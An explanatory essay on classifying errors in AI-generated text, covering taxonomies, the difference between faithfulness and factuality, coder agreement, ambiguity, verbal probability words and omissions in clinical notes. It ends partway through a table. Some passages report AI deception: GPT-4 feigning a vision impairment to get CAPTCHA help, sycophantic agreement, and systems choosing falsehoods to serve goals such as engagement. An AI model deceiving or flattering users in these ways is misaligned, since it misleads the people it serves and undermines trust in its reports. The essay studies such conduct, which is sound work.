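# Errors in AI-generated information: the kinds, how each is checked, and who is responsible

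## What counts as an error in AI-generated information

AI-generated information is text that a computer program composes in answer to a request, such as a chatbot's reply, the summary above search results or a draft report. People rely on it for medical, legal and financial questions and for trivia, and some of it is wrong. An output can be too vague to count as right or wrong, or it can contain a false statement that nobody wanted or that somebody chose because it would mislead. The distinction matters in practice if reviewers should handle these errors differently or if different people should be responsible for them.

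### How the text comes about, and who handles it

The programs in question are large language models, which work with tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, a model uses patterns from an enormous body of training text to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "This supplement has strong clinical", the word "evidence" is very likely because people so often write those words together, whatever the trials of this supplement found. The communication researcher Shao (2025) points out in *Beyond Misinformation* that this procedure produces fluent and fitting language but does not guarantee accuracy. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and many products fetch web pages or documents and add them to the text that the model continues.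 These additions make errors rarer but don't eliminate them.

Several parties are involved in producing and using AI-generated information. The developer builds the model. The deployer, such as a shop with a chat assistant on its website, offers the model to others in a product or service. The user asks for the output. A reviewer, who may be a person or another program, checks the output before anyone relies on it, though much output is never reviewed. The reader, who may not be the user, believes or doubts the text.

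The EU's AI Act defines these roles a little differently. In its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is a "provider", and a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A law firm that drafts letters with a chatbot is therefore a deployer, although in ordinary speech it is a user. Someone who asks the same chatbot about their own anxiety is neither a provider nor a deployer.

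AI-generated information can also affect the person it is about. In *Recital 13*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers acknowledge that a system may affect people other than its deployer. For *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact found AI-made videos in which a fake version of Professor Taylor-Robinson talked about the menopause, a subject on which he is not an expert. He was not the user, and the videos put his reputation at risk whether or not he believed them.

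### Four questions and three classes

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, and it is the unit that reviewers check. Four questions sort most of what can go wrong with one:

1. **Meaning.** Is its meaning definite?
2. **Truth.** Does it agree with the world? (The technical word is factuality.)
3. **Support.** If the model had a source or instructions to work from, does the claim agree with them? (The technical word is faithfulness.)
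4. **Aim.** Did anyone, a person or the AI system itself, aim to mislead?

The meaning of a passage has to be settled before anyone can say whether it is true. A passage is *unclear content* if it has several possible readings, or none definite enough to check. If the meaning is definite, a false or unsupported claim is an *unintentional error* when neither a person nor the system aimed at the falsehood. A false claim is a *deliberate falsehood* when a person or the system chose it because it would mislead. Each claim is classified separately, so a long answer can contain all three.

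Whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it need to be checked separately, because a claim can pass one check and fail the other. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025) opens with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A reviewer who only compared the summary with its source could have found a match and passed it. A claim can also be true but unsupported. For example, a summary of a medical leaflet might add a correct fact that the leaflet lacks, which does no harm to someone who wants to know about the medicine but misleads someone who needs to know what the leaflet told patients.

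The question of aim is harder to answer than the others. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system makes only true statements, which anyone can test by checking the statements against the facts. An honest system makes only statements it believes, even if some are false. Testing for honesty therefore requires knowing what the system believes, and it is not settled what "belief" means for an AI system. Aim is similarly hard to test, in people as well as AI systems, because intentions can't be observed directly in a text.

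Some outputs do not fit well into any of the three classes. True claims can leave a reader with a false belief because of what they omit or how they are framed. A system may also produce claims without regard to whether they are true, and these are not quite mistakes or lies.

### Misinformation and disinformation

Researchers had terms for false information before language models arrived, and they use one of them, "misinformation", in two senses. Some use it for all false content, while others use it only for false content that nobody intended to be false or to cause harm.

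Experts disagree about whether misinformation has to be unintentional. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, which ran from December 2022 to January 2023, 150 academics who study the subject chose between six definitions. The most popular was "false and misleading information", with 43%, followed by the same phrase with "spread unintentionally" added, with 30%. Across all six, about 60% preferred a definition that leaves out intention, and about 40% preferred one that covers only unintentional spread. The narrower kind was preferred by 57% of the researchers who use qualitative methods, against 30% of those who use quantitative ones. Yet 75% of all the experts agreed that lies are a form of misinformation, so at least one in ten must have defined misinformation as unintentional and also counted lies as an example of it. These two views can be consistent, because people who believe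 a lie pass it on in good faith, but the word is ambiguous unless it is defined.

Here, misinformation means any false information, and disinformation means false information that someone spreads to deceive. This broad definition of misinformation suits AI output because a person can identify misinformation by checking a claim against the evidence, without knowing where the claim came from.

Defining disinformation by deception is also a contested choice. The best-known alternative, Wardle and Derakhshan's 2017 framework, which is presented on the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* page, defines the terms by harm. In the wording quoted by the Social Science Research Council, disinformation is false and "deliberately created to harm" a person, group, organisation or country. Read literally, this excludes medical evidence that a seller invents purely for money, with no ill will towards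 customers, though a definition based on deception would include it.

Some philosophers would drop intention from the definition of disinformation. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, hold that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead. They cite convinced conspiracy theorists and "black-box" AI systems, whose workings nobody can inspect, as sources of disinformation that have neither. Ausili (2025), in *The inseparable link between disinformation and attitudes*, objects that an earlier version of the view, which defines disinformation as whatever content tends to generate ignorance, is too broad. The objection seems right for sorting errors, because if a model's unintended error and a seller's fraud both count as disinformation, the word no longer separates them. Simion and Kelp do have a point about damage, which comes up again in the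 dispute over hallucinations.

### Are hallucinations a separate kind?

A hallucination is a plausible claim by a language model that is false or has no support. Shao argues that hallucinations are a distinct kind of inaccuracy because there is no communicator with intentions behind them. Researchers explain human misinformation by biased thinking, motivated reasoning or attempts to deceive, and remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy often assume such a communicator. In Shao's account, a hallucination gets through when weaknesses coincide in the training data, the training process and the checks meant to stop bad outputs.

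Shao then arranges the cases in a ring, according to how much control people have over the falsehood. Shao places the maker of a malicious deepfake on the side of strong control, along with the user whose badly worded request causes the error. Developers have less direct control when a well-meant restriction distorts the output. Hallucinations are on the opposite side, because a person starts the process but does not determine which falsehood comes out.

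The argument establishes a difference in cause but is less consistent about what that difference amounts to. The article introduces hallucinations as a distinct form of misinformation but ends by calling them different from misinformation. Only the first can be right under Shao's definition of misinformation, which is any content that contradicts the best available evidence. The ring also measures only human control. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which a false statement served a goal that the AI system was pursuing. For example, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out of websites. The absence of human intent therefore does not settle whether the AI system was aiming at a falsehood.

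One objection is that how a false claim arose doesn't matter to the reader. Someone who puts off treatment because of it loses the same time whether a model guessed or a seller lied. Shi and colleagues' definition reflects this view, since they call an output deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, whatever process produced it. Shao leaves the matter partly open, suggesting that hallucinations may persuade because they are fluent and sound authoritative, but saying that this still needs testing.

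I think the objection is right about harm and correction, since the reader needs the same correction in either case. But it does not apply to prevention. A fine may stop a seller, but it will not fix a model that lacks the facts, which needs better data or a source to read.

### One sentence, four origins

Shi and colleagues use the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety" to show that different processes can produce identical words. A reviewer would first establish what the sentence means, including whether "strong" requires several large trials or only one, and whether "anxiety" is a diagnosed disorder or nerves before an exam. If the surrounding text settles both points and the published trials turn out to be mixed, the claim is false. It might still match its source if the user had given the model the maker's brochure to summarise. The sentence alone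 does not show the aim behind it.

Shi and colleagues describe three possible origins. The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence with the usual wording. It may have access to the mixed evidence but agree with a user who already believes in the supplement, because its training rewarded agreement over accuracy. Or the system may pursue an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user thinks well of the supplement.

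A fourth origin of false claims is a seller who asks an AI to write them. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking outlet, identified 232 Facebook accounts that use AI-made health content to push supplements and guides, with more than 81 million followers between them. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* covers a lawsuit alleging that nearly all the "doctors" in one supplement brand's TikTok posts were AI-generated and fictitious. But a false claim published under a shop's name is weak evidence that the seller asked for it, since the seller may have requested an honest product description and received a hallucination.

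Telling the origins apart takes evidence from outside the sentence:

| Origin | Class | Evidence that would point to it | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Unintentional error | The claim varies between attempts, or disappears once the model has the trial reports to read | The user, by asking again |
| Trained habit of agreeing | Unintentional error | The claim appears when the user sounds convinced and goes when the user sounds doubtful | The user or a reviewer, by rewording the request |
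| Objective of the system | Deliberate falsehood by the AI system | The claim appears only where a false belief serves the objective; the model's written reasoning or internal states show that it chose the claim for that purpose | The deployer in part, the developer more fully |
| Seller's order | Deliberate falsehood by a person | The seller's instructions to the system, and proof that the seller knew about the trials | The seller, or a court that demands the records |

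None of these tests is conclusive. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it at every attempt, so a stable answer does not rule out missing knowledge. Agreement is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues think that most of it is a side effect of training, but a system that understood how people rate its answers could agree in the same words to win good ratings. They add that both explanations can hold at once, since a weak goal can slightly favor an output that training had already made likely. They conclude that the class of a misleading output depends on which explanation the evidence supports best and is "not a property of the output itself".

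The people closest to the harm tend to have the least of that evidence. A reader sees only the sentence, while companies hold the instructions and training records and may have reasons to keep them private. *Information hazards as activity and content* offers a way to proceed without that evidence by separating the duty to act quickly against false content from the duty of diligence before accusing anyone of spreading it on purpose. A reviewer can remove the supplement claim on the strength of the trials alone, but should not yet accuse the seller of lying.

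Evans and colleagues go further and propose a standard for AI systems that applies regardless of intention. Systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false. Because the public record includes trials with mixed results, the supplement sentence would probably fail that standard whether it came from ignorance, agreement or a goal. They also see a risk in judging systems by their beliefs instead, because a system that is rewarded for false statements and penalised only for dishonest ones has an incentive to believe the falsehoods. Still, they treat truthfulness as a starting point and leave room for later standards that distinguish motivated untruths from random ones.

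## How existing classifications sort the errors

Asking about meaning, truth, support and aim is one way to sort faulty output, and researchers have proposed many others. Their classifications differ mostly in whether they sort errors by their form, by what they contradict, by their cause or by the harm they do.

An invented example makes them easier to compare. A town library posts this notice:

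> The library closes for repairs from 3 to 14 March. You can return loans that fall due during the closure without a fine until 21 March.

A member of staff asks a chatbot for a summary to put on the website and gets this:

> The library, which opened in 1962, closes for repairs from 3 to 24 March. You can return loans that fall due during the closure without a fine. The director, Helen Marsh, called the repairs "long overdue".

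Suppose the library did open in 1962, and Marsh is its director but never said those words. The summary then contains a true addition, a wrong date and an invented quotation, and it leaves out the deadline for returns.

### By form, and by what the error contradicts

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *AI hallucination*, sorted 243 of ChatGPT's errors by form. They started with a list of types from earlier research, which three coders refined over several rounds of trial coding. The final list has eight main types, divided into 31 subtypes. The main types are factual errors, logic errors, reasoning errors, mathematical errors, unfounded fabrication, overfitting, faulty text output and "other errors". The list is now mainly of historical interest, and its types are not all of the same kind. Anyone can see a mathematical error on the page, but overfitting, in its usual sense, means that a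 model has learned its training examples too closely, which nobody can see in a single answer.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older pair of terms that classifies errors by comparing the output only with its source. An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, and an *extrinsic* error is a statement that cannot be confirmed from the source. The wrong date in the library summary is intrinsic. The opening year and the quotation are both extrinsic, although the year is correct and the quotation is invented.

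This is the difference between faithfulness and factuality, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define it formally. Let R be the reference text, let c be any claim in the answer, and read R ⊨ c as "R gives enough evidence for c". The answer counts as hallucinated

- under faithfulness, if for at least one claim R ⊭ c, meaning that the reference does not support it;
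- under factual correctness, if for at least one claim R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that the reference contradicts it, or if the claim is specific enough to verify and is false.

The two definitions agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, such as the opening year.

The choice of definition can greatly change an error rate. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models, had a person label each for factual correctness, and then had larger models judge them under each definition. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the faithfulness of 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B, it flagged 144 of the 147 that the person had accepted. When it judged factual correctness instead, it flagged only 40 of them, but the number of bad answers it missed rose from none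 to 17. False alarms from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell only from 28 to 24, so the effect depends on the judge as well as on the definition. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the researchers used. Valjakka and colleagues don't think factual correctness is always the right definition, since someone who wants a summary usually wants only what the source contains.

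Xu and colleagues use both ideas and divide them further, into 11 types that they assembled from earlier research. Seven concern faithfulness:

- doing a different task from the one requested
- missing a requirement of the task, such as its length
- contradicting the input
- adding baseless information
- omitting information
- contradicting oneself
- rambling or repeating

The other four concern factuality. A factual recall error is a single wrong fact. A factual inference error is a mix-up of facts, such as confusing two people or periods. A fabricated entity is something that does not exist, and a fictional attribution is an invented claim or quotation about something real.

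This scheme has a label for every error in the library summary, but the quotation fits two of them, baseless information and fictional attribution. The detection program that Xu and colleagues trained on the scheme would also be of limited use here, because it marks only one faulty stretch of text per output. They acknowledge that real outputs often contain several.

### By how the error came about

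Shi and colleagues, who gave the earlier supplement example, classify misleading output along three dimensions. The first is how far the system was pursuing a goal, from "behavioral" (a side effect of training) to "strategic". The second is the object, or what the output misleads people about: the world, the system's own certainty, its reasoning, its sources, its capabilities or, in strategic cases only, its future commitments or objectives. The third is the mechanism, which can be fabrication, omission or "pragmatic distortion" (true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis). They took the objects from what existing studies measure and the mechanisms from philosophers' work on human deception.

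The first dimension is the hardest to apply. An output counts as behavioral when there is no evidence that the system chose it to advance a goal, and a single library summary is very unlikely to contain such evidence. "Behavioral" is therefore partly a default, and a reviewer may use it only because nobody has looked for evidence of a goal.

The mechanisms are more practical, and Shi and colleagues used them to survey 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. They report that all 50 test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on misleading framing. Those three are a social deduction game, a test of whether models go along with a user's flattering view of themselves, and a test of unethical persuasion, and none has misleading framing as its main subject. The count for fabrication is slightly too high, since their own table lists AbstentionBench, which tests whether models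 decline unanswerable questions, under omission alone. The imbalance is still real, and a model could do well on most of these benchmarks and still leave out the library's deadline. The imbalance is understandable, because to test for omission, someone has to specify what the answer should have included, and to test framing, someone has to judge what readers would infer.

The survey also found that twenty-one benchmarks deal with claims about the world but only three deal with sources, the category that includes invented citations and quotations.

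### By the harm

Another approach starts from cases that went wrong in public. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from two public databases by what failed, what harm followed and who suffered it. They began with categories from earlier research, revised them as they read, and ended with 14 kinds of failure and 41 kinds of harm.

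Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, followed by problems with how developers collect and process data (86) and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80). Hallucination accounted for 56. These counts do not show that people's lies outnumber models' mistakes, because only 219 of the systems produced text and many of the malicious cases were deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. News reports also favor sensational cases, and a wrong date on a library website would probably never reach a database. The data on who was harmed is more informative. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, usually because of something a user did. When users themselves were harmed, hallucination was most often the cause.

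In *Safe and Unsafe Information*, Spagnoletti and Baskerville (2025) instead classify information by whether it is safe to release. They call it unsafe if it is incorrect, protected (such as trade secrets or private data) or dangerous (such as bomb-making instructions). They derived these categories from four published lists of AI risks, then compared them with interviews of 15 Italian executives and 14 student reports on companies that use AI. This comparison can show whether the categories cover the risks that companies see, but not whether two people would put the same output in the same category.

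These classifications treat a partly incorrect text as entirely incorrect. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to publish the library summary, but it doesn't help the staff member who has to correct it.

The six schemes would label the summary roughly as follows:

| Scheme | True addition (1962) | Wrong date | Missing deadline | Invented quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | No error | Factual error | Perhaps "other errors" | Unfounded fabrication |
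| Intrinsic and extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Neither | Extrinsic |
| Xu and colleagues | Baseless information | Contradiction with the input | Information omission | Baseless information or fictional attribution |
| Shi and colleagues | Not misleading | Fabrication about the world | Omission about the world | Fabrication about a source |
| Li and colleagues | No failure | Hallucination | Hallucination, if it misleads | Hallucination |
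| Spagnoletti and Baskerville | Part of an incorrect text | Incorrect | Part of an incorrect text | Incorrect |

Every scheme that checks single claims classifies the date and the quotation as errors. The schemes differ on the other two columns. Whether the opening year is an error depends on what the summary is for, as with the medical leaflet summary discussed earlier. Any scheme that examines only what the text contains misses the omitted deadline, although that is the error most likely to cost a borrower money.

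### Whether coders agree

A classification is of little use if two careful people apply it differently. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark half of the outputs as faulty, they will agree on about half of all outputs by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

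People agree fairly well on whether an answer contains an error. When two people labelled 300 of the answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, their kappa was 0.81. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers four languages, reports kappas from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English for judging the presence and type of error together. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, lists its rules for borderline cases. For example, when the main answer was correct but its supporting evidence was false, coders counted the answer as hallucinated but marked only the evidence as wrong.

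Agreement can be much lower when coders have to infer something that is not stated. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports agreement of 0.883 for overt errors about sums of money, 0.657 for explicit but less obvious errors, and 0.451 for claims that the text only implies. Low agreement can distort results, and the study attributes one model's high rate of implied errors to the detection method rather than to the model. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of AI systems that repair software, two annotators' initial agreement was 0.82 for errors in the repair but only 0.49 for errors in the system's understanding.

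*ClinHallu* (2026) is an exception. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds labelled the stage of a model's reasoning at which an error arose, and their kappas were between 0.82 and 0.86, not far below their 0.92 for whether the answer was correct. They may have agreed this closely because the reasoning was written out for them to inspect. If so, agreement depends on whether coders can see the evidence for a label, not on whether the label concerns a cause.

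The remaining evidence is weaker. *HAD* reports that two of its authors agreed 80.56% of the time, without a correction for chance, when checking whether errors planted by a model fitted the intended type. Planted errors are also likely to be clearer examples than natural ones. Li and colleagues had two coders label most of the incidents separately and settle every disagreement by discussion. This produces one label per case but does not measure how easily other people could reproduce it.

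Coders can agree closely on a distinction that is not worthwhile. The coders for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 under a rule that a wrong answer given with hesitation is an "error" and not a "hallucination". Most other schemes would count the same answer as a hallucination, and a reviewer would have to correct it under either label.

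### A test of usefulness

Agreement is necessary, then, but something else has to decide which distinctions to keep. One test is that a distinction earns its place if it changes the check to run or the party who answers for the error. The argument for it has four premises:

1. People who review output sort errors in order to decide what to do about them.
2. What they have to decide is how to check a claim and, if it is wrong, who should answer for it.
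3. Each extra distinction has a cost, because coders need more training and agree less often.
4. If two labels call for the same check and point to the same party, nobody loses anything when the labels are merged.

A distinction that changes neither how an error is checked nor who is responsible for it is therefore not worth the effort of making. The kappas above give the third premise some support, and the fourth is nearly self-evident if the second is accepted. The first two are easier to dispute. Developers also sort errors, to learn what to repair, and researchers sort benchmarks to find out what nobody is testing, as Shi and colleagues did. A distinction that fails the test may still be valuable to them, so the test applies only to reviewers and those who assign responsibility.

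Contradicted and unsupported claims clearly need different checks. A reader can find the wrong date by comparing the summary with the notice, but has to look elsewhere, or ask Marsh, to find out whether she said those words.

Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, built a whole scheme on this principle for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, in industrial maintenance. Each of their five types needs a certain amount of context to detect:

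- A *factual* error is visible within a single step.
- A *referential* error, such as citing an earlier result that never existed, requires the history of the run.
- A *logical* error, a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, also requires the history.
- A *procedural* error, such as skipping a required step, requires the prescribed workflow.
- A *scope* error, in which an agent acts outside its role, requires the definitions of the roles.

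Human reviewers found errors in 68.3% of 225 runs. Procedural errors made up 38.5% of the failures, and a reviewer who read only the final answers could easily have missed these procedural errors.

The distinction between factual recall errors and factual inference errors is less useful. A human reviewer would look the facts up in both cases, and Xu and colleagues' detection program often confuses the two. The distinction does have some use for the program, however. When the researchers gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia, its F1 score, which combines how many errors it catches with how often its alarms are right, rose from 27 to 52 out of 100 for inference errors but only from 36 to 38 for recall errors. The test set had just 54 inference errors and 66 recall errors, so the difference is suggestive at most.

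Other distinctions pass the test because they change who is responsible. Different parties are responsible for hallucinations and malicious use, and Spagnoletti and Baskerville link protected information mainly to civil law and dangerous information to criminal law. But their "incorrect" category is too broad by this test. It includes both hallucinations and scams, although scams, unlike most hallucinations, have an author who intended them.

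Overlapping categories complicate any test based on what each label changes. Badave and colleagues found more than one type of error in 48.7% of the faulty runs they examined. Some of this overlap disappears if reviewers label single claims instead of whole outputs, as with the wrong date and the invented quotation in the library summary. But a single claim can also involve two failures that were both necessary for the harm. When AI-generated falsehoods reached a court, Li and colleagues coded both hallucination and "improper use", because the system had invented the material and the user had failed to verify it. This kind of overlap keeps percentages from adding up to 100, but a reviewer can still run two checks or name two parties. The test works as long as a label counts as useful when it adds or replaces a check or a party.

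Reviewers often do not know the cause of an error, and sometimes learn its kind only after checking it. For example, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) labels a claim a contradiction if the reference medical texts refute it, and a fabrication if they neither support nor refute it. Because the label depends on the result of the check, reviewers cannot use it to choose which check to run. The label may also be wrong, because a true claim that is missing from the texts would count as a fabrication.

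This objection is right that the kind of error can't determine the first check, because a reviewer has to start with the text and any available source. The result of that check can still determine the next step. A refuted claim needs correcting, while an undecided one needs a wider search or should be removed. Labels for the aim behind an error should come later still, because they depend on evidence from outside the text that nobody would gather for every wrong date. Until someone gathers that evidence, "cause unknown" is a more accurate label than "behavioral".

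**Severity.** Errors of the same kind can differ greatly in the harm they cause. A wrong opening year for a library and a wrong dose of a medicine are both factual errors, but a reviewer should not treat them alike. Valjakka and colleagues note that yes-or-no labels cannot record severity. The simplest remedy is to rate severity separately from kind, since neither can be inferred from the other.

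A reviewer who cannot check everything should consider the severity of a possible error before its kind, because severity determines which claims to check and how much effort they deserve. The test of usefulness doesn't cover this decision. In the library summary, the dates and the terms for returning books should come first, since people will act on them. The kind of error then helps determine how to check them. The reviewer can check both against the notice, provided they also look for anything the summary has left out.

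## Unclear content and true statements that mislead

The sentence about returns in the chatbot's library summary is true, but it misleads borrowers because it leaves out the deadline. Other output contains no false claim because nobody can tell exactly what it means.

### Four ways to be unclear

A sentence is *ambiguous* if it has two or more meanings. It is *vague* if it depends on a word whose meaning has no sharp boundary, and *underspecified* if it leaves out a detail that its truth depends on, such as a time, a place or a group of people. *Empty hedging* adds so many qualifications that the sentence commits its writer to nothing.

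| Kind | Example | What a reviewer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The library reopens next Friday." | Whether "next" means this coming Friday or the one after |
| Vagueness | "The closure will be short." | How many days still count as short |
| Underspecification | "The library closes at six." | Which branch, and on which days |
| Empty hedging | "Late returns may in some cases lead to a charge." | Nothing would help, because the sentence fits almost any policy on fines |

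A checker can't judge an unclear statement until someone chooses a reading, unless every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. If a statement says the library reopens "next Friday" and it reopens this coming Friday, the statement is right on one reading and wrong on the other, so the verdict depends on how the checker uses the word "next". If a statement calls a closure "short", a reviewer can accept it for a closure of one afternoon and reject it for one of three years, but must decide what counts as short before judging a closure of twelve days.

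A claim with empty hedging can't be checked, however it is read. "This supplement may help some people with anxiety" is consistent with a run of successful trials or a run of failed ones. A quick test is to ask what evidence would show the claim to be false.

Researchers do not always separate ambiguity from underspecification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists six kinds of "ambiguous" question. One kind contains a name that several people share, which is ambiguity in the sense used here. Another leaves out the year, as in "Who was the president?", which is underspecification. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two apart and defines underspecification formally. A question is underspecified if the possible situations that fit the known facts do not all give the same answer. The degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest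 number of further facts that is sure to settle the question. In the paper's example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify any of the four, so k is 3, although learning that it has gills would be enough to identify the shark.

### Answering without asking

Unclear questions are a common source of problems because language models mostly answer them without asking for clarification, and the answer can be definite even when the question isn't. A librarian who hears "When do you close?" might ask which branch the caller means.

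Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged about 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time instead of asking for clarification. They asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. That seems partly right, but most of the models also did badly at identifying the clear questions, so some of the apparent recognition was a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The models are also old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the strongest).

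More recent evidence comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of research agents, programs that search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. Wen and colleagues first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their questions after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, usually a limit on scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer. They then removed such details from the questions in three benchmarks and compared the reports that agents wrote with and without those details.

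When all the details were removed from the question, the reports covered 26% to 65% less of what the full question had asked for, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The accuracy of the citations hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, 71% of the cited documents supported their claims when the question was complete and 69% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reviewer who checked only the citations would therefore have missed the gaps in coverage. These results don't quite prove that the reports were as accurate as before, because the measure ignores claims without a citation. For another agent, DR Tulu, only about half of the cited documents supported their claims even when the question was complete.

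Some of the loss in coverage was unavoidable, because no agent can address a detail that nobody mentioned. An agent can still point out the gap, but in 48% to 93% of runs on the least specific questions, the agent gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. On those questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer.

Models that do ask questions tend to stop too early. Huang and colleagues let models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, request one missing fact at a time. In logic problems that needed two further facts, the models underestimated the number of facts needed about four times as often as they overestimated it. They solved the same kind of problem correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so the weakness was in asking for facts rather than in reasoning. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that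 most models, especially smaller ones, become less likely to ask as a conversation gets longer.

More questions are not always better, of course. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) treats a clarifying question as worth asking only for what it is expected to do for the user:

value of asking = expected outcome if the system asks and then acts − expected outcome if it acts at once

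A request for a picture of a family having breakfast leaves hundreds of details open, and most of them are not worth asking about. A chatbot can likewise answer "Who is the president?" without asking which year the user means, because nearly everyone means now. When the possible readings of a request are about equally likely and a wrong guess would have serious consequences, the chatbot should ask which one is meant or answer each separately.

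### What readers make of "likely"

A hedge such as "likely" commits the writer to some probability, but readers disagree widely about which one. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. Professionals within a single field can disagree even more. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Estimates from people who read the forecasts ranged from below 10% to 100%.

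Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether definitions help. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports that contained words such as "unlikely", and asked what range of probabilities the authors had in mind. They scored each reply by its overlap with the official range:

overlap = width of the part that both ranges share / width of the span that they cover together

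If a reader takes a probability word to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers followed the word in brackets. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word improved the overlap substantially.

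Language models interpret expressions of probability much as people do on average. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the rest higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. "Possible" is a poor choice of word because *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The experiment presented each expression on its own, so it does not show what probability a model means by "possible" in a real answer.

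An AI's answer can also mislead by leaving out how uncertain it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had participants read an AI's explanation of its answer and then estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the AI's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Their estimates improved when the explanation opened with words that matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may be out of date, but the effect of length depends on how readers respond and may well remain.

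Showing that "likely" was the wrong word usually takes a series of outcomes. If a system labels 100 claims "likely" and only 40 turn out to be true, it has misled readers who took the word to mean a 70% chance. Wintle and colleagues note that this kind of test is possible only when the words translate into numbers.

### What a summary leaves out

A *misleading truth* contains only true claims but leaves the reader with a false belief. The largest body of evidence is on omissions in medical notes.

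In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, for a total of 450 notes. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes. Two of them checked each sentence of a note for support in the transcript, and each sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

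The team reports that 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated and 3.45% omitted, but the first figure is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second a share of the much longer transcripts. Dividing the raw counts by the number of notes gives a fairer comparison:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
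| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
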